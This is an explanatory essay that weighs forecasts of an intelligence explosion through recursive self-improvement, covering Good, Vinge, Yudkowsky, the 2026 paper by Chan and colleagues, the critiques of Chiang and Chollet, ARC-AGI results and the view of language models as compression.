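# Critiques of singularity and superintelligence forecasts

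## What do forecasts of an intelligence explosion claim?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that many years of progress take place in months or less. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. People who forecast an intelligence explosion usually expect it to produce superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. "The singularity" is a looser name for the radical change that would follow.

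The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from the 1960s. For most of the time since, nobody knew how to build the machines it involved, but AI companies now use AI systems for a growing share of their own research, and some of their senior scientists consider an explosion a real possibility. Some critics deny that a mind can redesign itself to be more intelligent at will, or think that language models can only rework what people have already written. Others accept that AI speeds up research but expect harder problems, scarce computing power or slow experiments to limit the pace.

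### Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good took this to include machines better than itself, each of which could then do the same. He left the repetition implicit, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a chain in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each system is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. On this argument, the machines would soon far exceed human intelligence. The argument does not include estimates of how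 much better each machine would be or how long each design would take.

In an earlier version of the idea, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was constructed, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. Medicine and other sciences would then make "giant strides every month".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the name "singularity" for an intelligence explosion. John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s to describe ordinary technological progress that kept speeding up. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied it to the creation of superhuman intelligence, after which existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. He expected rapid change because humans, by trying out ideas in their heads, can solve many problems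 thousands of times faster than natural selection. A greater intelligence, he argued, would gain a similar advantage over humans and create still more intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals. I. J. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. Vinge, relying mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

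In the narrower mathematical sense, a singularity is a point in time at which a growing quantity becomes infinite, and some models of AI progress contain one. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite, since growth would hit some limit and the model would stop fitting.

The term "recursive self-improvement" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who also proposed a design called "seed AI". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a definition of seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry describes a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. The program would probably start with very little intelligence and reach the human level or beyond after many rounds of rewriting, whereas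 Good's loop starts with a machine that already surpasses every human.

Yudkowsky was also stricter about what counts as improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that the system must get better at improving, not just at some task. A chess program that plays against itself for a week may become much stronger at chess, but it is no better at designing chess programs. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later built fuller arguments on these ideas.

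### From rewriting code to doing research

A seed AI's intelligence is in its source code, unlike that of today's leading systems. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a vast set of numbers (its parameters) and a comparatively short program that combines them. The numbers are set through training rather than written by hand. A computer gives the model an enormous amount of text, compares its guess at each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its guesses. In later stages, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and the computer adjusts the numbers to favour whatever led to correct answers.

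Editing the short program therefore achieves little by itself. A better model needs a better training method, better data or more compute, the computing power used to train and run models and to test ideas about them. Researchers look for better methods by proposing a change, writing the code, trying it on small models and using the results to decide whether to include it in the next large training run. In the current version of the forecast, AI systems take over these jobs. They typically produce a newly trained model rather than an edited copy of themselves. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* of June 2026, describe the end point as a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add, "We are not there yet".

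Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that yields the same performance from less compute, or more performance from the same compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the developer can train that model at half the cost or spend the old budget on a more capable one. If each copy of a finished model needs half the compute to run, the same data centre can run twice as many copies. If those copies are doing AI research, the research staff doubles without adding chips.

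Chip factories take years to build, but a company can put a better model to work on its research almost immediately. Much of the present debate therefore concerns a software-only explosion, in which better algorithms and data drive progress while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this is plausible even if hardware stopped improving on the day AI became able to do all AI research.

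### The claim in September 2026

The most prominent recent statement of the forecast came on 28 September 2026, when Chan, Winter and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that AI could set off an intelligence explosion by automating AI research and development (R&D), and that governments should urgently prepare for it. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks that current AI is based on, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

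In the proposed mechanism, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's do, and that the company will devote all its capacity for running models to research, leaving none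 for customers.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how fast progress might become. Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take some 17 months, instead of 40 at a constant pace. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. This projection leaves out shortages of compute and data. Its inputs are also uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the plausible range includes feedback so weak that progress would slow down.

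Chan and colleagues are fairly confident about automation. They consider AI systems on track to do most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. About the explosion itself they are much more guarded. They write that "preliminary evidence" points to the possibility, and they name four frictions that could prevent it:

- research gets harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries;
- experiments need compute, and training needs data;
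- some tasks may resist automation;
- some steps simply take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

They call the evidence on compute mixed and say that they lack direct evidence on the slow steps. They judged that AI's productivity gains had not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. Even a successful explosion would eventually run into computational and physical limits. They give no probability for an explosion and no date for superintelligence.

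Summaries lose some of this caution. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, and mentioned only further down that the authors think this is far from certain. Two of the authors have made firmer predictions elsewhere. Lermen (2026) cites Pachocki's forecast of a fully automated research system by 2028 and Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI R&D without human involvement will exist by the end of that year. Both predictions are about automation, not how fast progress would be afterwards.

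### Claims that critics can reject one by one

A forecast of superintelligence through an intelligence explosion combines at least five claims:

1. AI contributes to AI research.
2. The contribution makes progress accelerate.
3. The acceleration continues for many doublings.
4. The change is sudden, taking months and not decades.
5. It yields superintelligence by a given date.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI contributes to AI research, but people disagree about how significant that contribution is. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who look at the same use of AI in research and interpret it differently. Some see the beginning of Good's loop, while others see something like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, discusses interviews in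 which AI researchers were similarly divided. They accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements compound into a runaway process.

AI can speed up research without making progress keep accelerating. Suppose that AI tools permanently double a company's research speed. The company then makes two years' worth of progress every year, which is a large gain, but its speed stays constant at that new level. For progress to keep accelerating, the better models that result must raise the speed again, and so must their successors.

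An acceleration can also fade early. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate requires efficiency to double between eight and nine times, multiplying it by 256 to 512. A critic can agree with them about everything up to the third doubling, when efficiency has risen eightfold, but expect the easy discoveries to run out after that.

Suddenness is a further question, because a process can accelerate for a long time and still give people years to react. In the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff" from a "soft" one, in which the complete transition takes years and people may disagree about when it began and ended. (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.)

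Forecasts that give dates, such as the scenario *AI 2027*, add an assumption about when the process starts. Good's twentieth-century estimate was wrong, but that does not affect the argument for the loop. Faster progress also does not necessarily mean greater intelligence. Ord observes that many recent models track only the efficiency of AI, so what explodes in them is the amount of research labour rather than the ability of each researcher. Steady progress could also lead to superintelligence without an explosion, so an argument against the explosion is not necessarily an argument against superintelligence.

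### Disagreement over the word

People on both sides often call this whole set of claims "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill ran into this problem while writing a paper on the subject with seven other economists. In a note for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, they report that everyone takes the term to involve feedback, in which what models can do affects how models improve. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any such feedback, Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark require full autonomy.

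Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the loosest of these definitions, since AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, but it has not begun under Favaro and Clark's. Two people could therefore disagree about whether it is under way while agreeing on every fact about AI research. The stricter definitions also differ from one another. A laboratory with no human staff would meet the requirement for autonomy, but its progress would not accelerate if new discoveries became harder to make as fast as its AI systems improved. Research by people and AI systems working together might accelerate without meeting that requirement.

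Even a single author can use the term in more than one sense. Cunningham's survey quotes Clark, in 2026, distinguishing between a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies rises at a compounding rate. "Singularity" also varies in meaning. The economist William Nordhaus defined it as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, without reference to intelligence.

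Cunningham and Whitfill ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they found no overwhelming evidence for any particular obstacle. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-only explosion. It is a weaker condition than an explosion, because the acceleration could sustain itself and still be slow.

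## Can a machine design a machine more intelligent than itself?

I. J. Good left one step of his argument undefended. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, but it might still be unable to design one better than itself. In two well-known essays, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the neural-network library Keras, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang deny that any single mind can do this. Chollet's is *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), and Chiang's is *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, March 2021). Both accept that human civilisation keeps improving its own abilities, but they think no individual, human or artificial, could do so alone.

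### The ladder and the knobs

Chiang opens with Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century theologian who argued that God is by definition the greatest being anyone can imagine, that a God who exists is greater than one who does not, and that God must therefore exist. Critics of this "ontological argument" reply that a definition cannot bring anything into existence. Chiang thinks Good made a similar mistake when he defined an ultraintelligent machine and derived an intelligence explosion from the definition.

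The comparison is a little unfair to Good, who argued only that an explosion would follow if people built such a machine. But Chiang is right that Good's definition, which compares the machine with people, cannot settle the factual question of whether the machine could improve on itself.

Chiang approaches the question through human intelligence, which he treats for convenience as a single number, the IQ. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130, and some have 160, but he points out that none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100 or make animals more intelligent. Going from 70 to 100 ought to be easier than the kind of step that believers in an intelligence explosion seem to imagine, in which a person with an IQ of 300 works out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350.

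The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who like Chiang rejects superintelligence, quotes the passage in *Superintelligence is a free lunch* but says he doesn't "really buy this sort of argument". A blog reply to Chiang, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objects that his steps are too large. Going from 300 to 350 sounds impossible, but going from 300 to 301 does not, and fifty such steps cover the same distance. This works only if the steps stay the same size. If each gain is a fifth of the one before, a million steps add up to barely more than the first three or four.

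People are also a poor test case because nobody can rebuild a brain. A teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, whereas an AI developer can change how a model learns, train a new one from scratch and throw away the failures.

Chiang expects a lack of understanding of how intelligent systems work to be an obstacle. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and he suspects that people will need most of their own 86 billion to understand those 302. Some believers in an intelligence explosion answer that an AI system could become more intelligent without anyone understanding how it works. Chiang replies that this assumes hidden "intelligence knobs" exist. He imagines a program as capable as an average human programmer, running at a hundred times normal speed for a year. He compares this to locking an ordinary person in a room for a century with one programming task, and he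 sees no reason to expect the result to be more intelligent than that person.

Events since 2021 have gone against Chiang's argument about intelligence knobs. Developers have made models far more capable by training larger ones on more data with more compute, although they understand only roughly what happens inside the models. The blog reply calls compute the main intelligence knob people have. But adding compute mostly takes money and chips, so this does not show that an intelligent system could raise its own intelligence by thinking. A software-only explosion would instead depend on AI systems finding better training methods.

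### The compiler that compiles itself

Chiang's most technical example is a compiler, a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. A programmer starts with a slow compiler that also produces slow programs. She writes the source code for a better compiler and translates it with the old one. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly, because the old compiler produced it. She then uses the new compiler to translate its own source code, which gives her a compiler that also runs fast.

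Further recompiling brings no more improvement. Suppose the slow version of the new compiler needed ten minutes to translate a large program and the recompiled version needs five. If she recompiles it again, the same rules applied to the same source code produce the same compiler, so that version and every later one will also need five minutes.

Yudkowsky had used the same example thirteen years earlier, in *Recursion, Magic* (2008), as an example of what he did *not* mean by recursive self-improvement. He also considered a more favourable case, in which the compiler has more tricks than it has time to try, so a faster version gets through more of them. If the first round makes it 20% faster and the gain grows in proportion to the work done, the next version is 20% × 1.2 = 24% faster than the original, and the one after that is 20% × 1.24 = 24.8% faster. The total speedup never passes 25%,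 because each addition is a fifth of the one before. If each addition were at least as large as the one before, the speedup would grow without limit.

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer to real self-modification. Lenat gave it rules of thumb for tasks such as designing fleets for a war game called Traveller, as well as rules for inventing new rules, and it could modify both. EURISKO became Traveller champion without having played a human opponent. But access to its own workings was not enough to keep it improving. Its changes to itself led to too few further changes, and it stalled even though Lenat stepped in to prune its rules.

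Unlike compiling, research can produce methods that were not in the system at the start. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from Anthropic about "compute multipliers", the company's term for methods that reduce the compute needed for training. Their effects multiply, so if a fourfold multiplier cuts the compute for a model from 100 units to 25, a later twofold multiplier cuts it to 12.5. The compiler in Chiang's story cannot do this because its source code never changes. The only large improvement in the story came from the programmer, who wrote new source code, and the forecast is that AI systems will do that work.

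AI systems can already do some of the work. In 2026 Claude wrote a working compiler for the programming language C. Willison quotes an expert reviewer who compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce. The reviewer thought that AI systems were good at assembling known techniques but struggled with the open-ended generalization that production-quality software needs. His verdict covers one project by a model that is no longer the latest, but that kind of generalization is the right thing to measure, because a system that only combines known techniques, as the compiler does, will eventually use them up.

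New methods bring about an explosion only if they keep speeding up the search for more methods. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky looked for this kind of feedback in chip design, at a time when computing power was doubling about every 18 months. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time only to about 17 months, because the speed of their own thinking limited progress. A commenter disputed this, pointing out that engineers cannot simulate modern chips on old hardware. If the engineers were instead software running on the chips they designed, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the whole endless series would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky called this scenario completely unrealistic, and physical limits would stop it well before then. AI systems that do AI research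 resemble these engineers in that more efficient models mean more copies available for research, but their experiments do not speed up in the same way.

### Is intelligence tied to its surroundings?

Chollet's essay starts instead from the claim that general intelligence does not exist. He writes that the intelligence of an octopus is specialized in being an octopus, and human intelligence in being human. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Chiang has a similar worry, and The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* quotes him asking, "How much can you optimize for generality?" A programmer can make a program better at a known purpose, but it is hard to see what to improve in a program that has to handle anything.

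Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, he points out, and most possible problems contain no pattern to find. The real world is full of patterns. His illustration is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

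(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before the first toss and at 151/227, or about two thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule soon does almost as well on any biased coin as someone who knew the bias beforehand, and it loses very little on a fair one. A person is more general still, and would spot the cycle in a coin that keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads for every toss. Some methods are therefore more general than others in the world people live in, even if none is best in every conceivable world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called Chollet's use of the theorem "not a promising sign".

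Hoel defended a looser version of the idea in 2017. He compared a superintelligence to an organism that outdoes every species at its own speciality, hardier than a tardigrade, quicker to multiply than bacteria and better at hunting than a pack of orcas. He argued that such a creature is easy to define but that evolution could never produce it, because adaptations that help in one environment do harm in another. In a later note he conceded that single AI systems had become good at many different tasks, and said he now expected human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, though still not superintelligence. Such trade-offs are real, but they did not prevent humans from becoming better than lizards at an enormous range of problems, and Hoel gives no reason to think that they start to prevent such gains at the human level.

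Chollet also argues that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and take over the world. Aaronson answered, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky's reply is more useful. All human brains have nearly the same design, and Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's. We can therefore infer little from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do, just as we could not predict from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would walk on the Moon.

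His other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. This shows that human experts are not the limit of what is possible, at least in Go. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can immediately determine who has won. Much of AI research lacks such a quick and reliable test of success.

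Chollet also argues that a single human lifetime is not enough to design intelligence, "or else, over billions of trials, it would have already occurred". A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, called this an argument against any unsolved problem ever being solved. The same reasoning would have ruled out powered flight in 1900. The historical record does support Chollet's milder point that people have needed many minds and many generations to get as far as they have.

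That milder point is the core of his essay, which argues that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Children who grow up without human company never acquire normal language, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not have done physics. Yudkowsky accepts that minds need input but denies that they need decades of it. He argues that human brains evolved with other people around, so there was no selection pressure for brains that could manage without them. A designer could build a machine without that dependence, and could load stored knowledge directly into it. Language models partly support this, since their training gives every copy a large share of written culture from the start.

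Chollet's last premise is about speed. Science already improves itself, because its discoveries yield better tools for making discoveries. But he says physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and each generation of scientists needs longer training and works in a narrower field. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, agreed with parts of the essay but thought scientific progress had been accelerating, precisely because scientists use its results to make more progress.

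Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracy and expects a unified mind to avoid the problem. He also rejects Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had only ordinary computers, he guesses that progress would speed up about fiftyfold.

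As Yudkowsky points out, world economic output refutes the claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice. But steady exponential growth is not an explosion, because each doubling takes as long as the last. Chollet's best evidence is that advances take more and more effort, which economists studying whether ideas are getting harder to find have confirmed in many fields.

### Could copies of a model form a civilisation?

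Chiang accepts that AI programs could take over the role people play in technological progress, but he asks how many it would take. The safest plan would be to reproduce all of civilisation in software, with eight billion human-equivalent AIs. A smaller number might be enough, but he doubts it could be much smaller. The Manhattan Project drew its scientists from the combined populations of the United States and Europe. In 2021 developers could not create even one human-equivalent AI, and they might have to create several thousand to obtain one physicist, because only one person in several thousand can earn a doctorate in physics.

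This calculation assumes that talent varies among AI systems as it does among people. But a developer trains a model once and can run as many copies as the available chips allow, so if one copy can do the work of an expert, all of them can. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researcher-equivalents at a single company is far below eight billion, but all 20 million would be working on AI. Barak made the general point in 2017, writing that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

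The copies would not have to build a civilisation from nothing either. In *Until Its Time Comes*, Jetse de Vries agrees with Chiang that improvement happens at the level of civilisation, but sees no reason to leave AI out. AI systems learn from what people produce, and researchers use them to develop the next ones. A more recent analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), likewise describes how AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres could carry out recursive improvement together, without any AI rewriting itself.

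Chiang and Chollet therefore give good reasons to doubt that a lone program could rewrite itself into a superintelligence, as in the original idea of seed AI. Their reasons are much weaker against a large community of AIs doing research with access to human knowledge, laboratories and data centres, since such a community might be able to improve itself if civilisations can.

Copies of one model probably share the same blind spots, whereas human scientists with different training are more likely to catch one another's mistakes. The copies would also have to coordinate. Yudkowsky describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of players who chose their moves together in an online forum, with four strong players leading them. He uses it to argue against Chollet that a crowd can be less capable than one person. The game is equally a reason to doubt that 20 million copies would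 achieve what 20 million well-organised researchers could.

### Chollet's change of view and the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet has since changed his mind about how capable AI systems are. He measures their capability with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests he began in 2019 to see how well a system handles problems it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

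People can manage all three benchmarks. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Ordinary people average 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and at least two people have solved each task. Humans can complete every game in ARC-AGI-3.

General-purpose language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

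Scores fell again on newer tests but soon rose. The table combines these results with figures from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, and from its current leaderboard, *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7–87.5% | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3 (medium setting) | – | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
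| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9%* |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100%* |

\* With a set-up that uses the developer's own tools for managing the model's memory.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%. Small teams have also caught up on the older test, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on it, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner.

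An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many moves it needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves for each level as its human baseline. It had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they could complete. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2017 description of AI as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks".

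Chollet's point about external tools has held up better. Before GPT-6 appeared, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, placed existing models inside a program that made them write each game's rules as code, check the code against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without this program and 95% with it. Much of the ability therefore came from outside the model, as Chollet would predict. But the program is software, which AI systems can also write. In another set-up, GPT-6 Astra built its own maze solvers, planners and small code libraries for the games. If intelligence lies largely in tools, an AI system that improves its tools is improving its own intelligence in Chollet's sense.

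Chollet can accept higher scores without accepting that an intelligence explosion will follow. In 2017 he already thought a system that keeps learning could count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), but he dismissed the explosion because of bottlenecks that no puzzle test measures. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and it notes that the foundation's games are far more limited and predictable than the real world. It is now considering how future tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

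## Is a language model a blurred copy of its training text?

A large population of AI researchers could advance knowledge only if they could discover things nobody had written down. A second New Yorker essay by Ted Chiang, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), gives a reason to doubt that language models can. Chiang compares ChatGPT to a photograph blurred by too much compression, which Willison (2023) called a "brilliant analogy". The essay does not discuss self-improvement, but if a model is only a degraded copy of human writing, it is hard to see how it could outdo the people who produced that writing, let alone design something better than itself.

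### Lossless and lossy compression

Compressing data means storing it in less space. Lossless compression lets the user recover the original exactly. For instance, a program might store a row of 500 white dots followed by 20 black ones as "500 white, 20 black". Lossy compression saves more space by discarding detail, so the user recovers only an approximation. MP3 files leave out sounds that people can barely hear, and JPEG files leave out slight variations in colour. People generally use lossless methods for text and computer programs, where one wrong character can do great damage, and lossy methods for pictures, music and video.

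Strong lossy compression leaves faults known as compression artefacts, such as the fuzziness of a very small JPEG file. These are usually easy to notice, but Chiang begins with some that were not. In 2013 a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox photocopier. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored only one of any scanned patches that looked alike and printed it in place of the others, and it had treated the three labels as alike. The copied numbers were sharp, so nothing on the copy showed that two of them were wrong.

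Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose the internet forever and has a server with room for only 1% of the text on the Web. No lossless method could shrink the text that far, so this person writes a program that finds statistical regularities in the text and stores those instead. The program can't reproduce exact quotations, but it can answer questions with the gist of what the Web contained. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this program.

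Chiang thinks the analogy explains why chatbots make things up. With 99% of the original gone, the program must fill the gaps with plausible material, and a false statement in good English is as hard to spot as the wrong numbers on the floor plan. He also uses the analogy to explain why chatbots seem to understand what they write. If ChatGPT could reproduce the Web exactly, it would answer with quotations, and people would see it as a slightly better search engine. Because it rephrases, it resembles a student putting ideas into her own words, and readers credit it with an understanding that Chiang thinks it lacks.

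### Why predicting text is the same as compressing it

Chiang himself describes the best objection to his analogy. Any compression program could somewhat shrink a file of a million worked arithmetic examples, but the smallest version would probably be a calculator program, which could rebuild every example and also solve problems the file never contained. Similarly, a program that encodes the rule that force equals mass times acceleration can leave out many of the words when it compresses a physics article. Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for the best lossless compression of one gigabyte of Wikipedia, partly because he believes that the strongest compression requires understanding. The zip format reduces the file to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115 megabytes.

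Chiang argued that language models such as GPT-3 had not learned the rules of arithmetic. GPT-3 nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but it was right only 10% of the time with five-digit numbers, apparently because it did not carry the 1. It could not simply have memorised its correct answers, though, because few web pages contain any particular sum.

The link between prediction and compression is exact, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Suppose that a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and that the model gives the actual next word a probability of p. The best possible code then spends

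−log₂(p) bits

on that word, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. A word with p = 1/2 costs 1 bit, as much as reporting a coin toss. A word with p = 1/1024 costs 10 bits, because it takes ten binary digits to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. The table applies the formula to Chiang's physics example, with invented probabilities for a weak model and a strong one.

| Next word after "Force" | Weak model: probability | Cost | Strong model: probability | Cost |
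|---|---|---|---|---|
| equals | 1/64 | 6 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| mass | 1/1024 | 10 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| times | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| acceleration | 1/1024 | 10 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Total | | 30 bits | | 6 bits |

Arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the ideal total. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each possible next word, each as wide as that word's probability. It keeps the actual word's stretch, divides it in the same way for the following word, and repeats this until the text ends. Likely words narrow the stretch only a little, so a short binary fraction can identify a number inside the final stretch. The receiver retraces the steps with the same model and recovers the text exactly.

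Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average of −log₂(p) over the actual next words. This average is also the average number of bits per word in the compressed text, so training a model to predict better also trains it to compress better.

The compression in this case is lossless, but that need not contradict Chiang. A lossless version of the training text would have two parts, the model and the string of bits that corrects its guesses. Developers have no use for the corrections and keep only the model, so they lose whatever it could not predict.

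### How much of the text does a model hold?

Most AI companies disclose little about their training data, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and every training stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Its main training run covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or 22 terabytes at the four bytes per token used in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). That is about 340 times the size of the model, whereas the text on Chiang's imaginary server had to be compressed only a hundredfold.

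Comparing raw sizes exaggerates the gap between a model and its training text, because much of any text is predictable. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly to 8.3% of its size. The common program gzip compressed it to 32.3%. If Olmo 3's training text compressed as well as Wikipedia, it would still take up about 1.8 terabytes, nearly 30 times the size of the model.

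A model cannot use all of its 64 gigabytes to store text, either. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested small models by training them on random symbols. Random symbols have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The number of bits the model saves in encoding the data therefore shows how much it has memorised. The models memorised small data sets completely, but with larger ones the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the larger Olmo 3 could memorise about 14 gigabytes, which is less than 1% of the size of its compressed training text.

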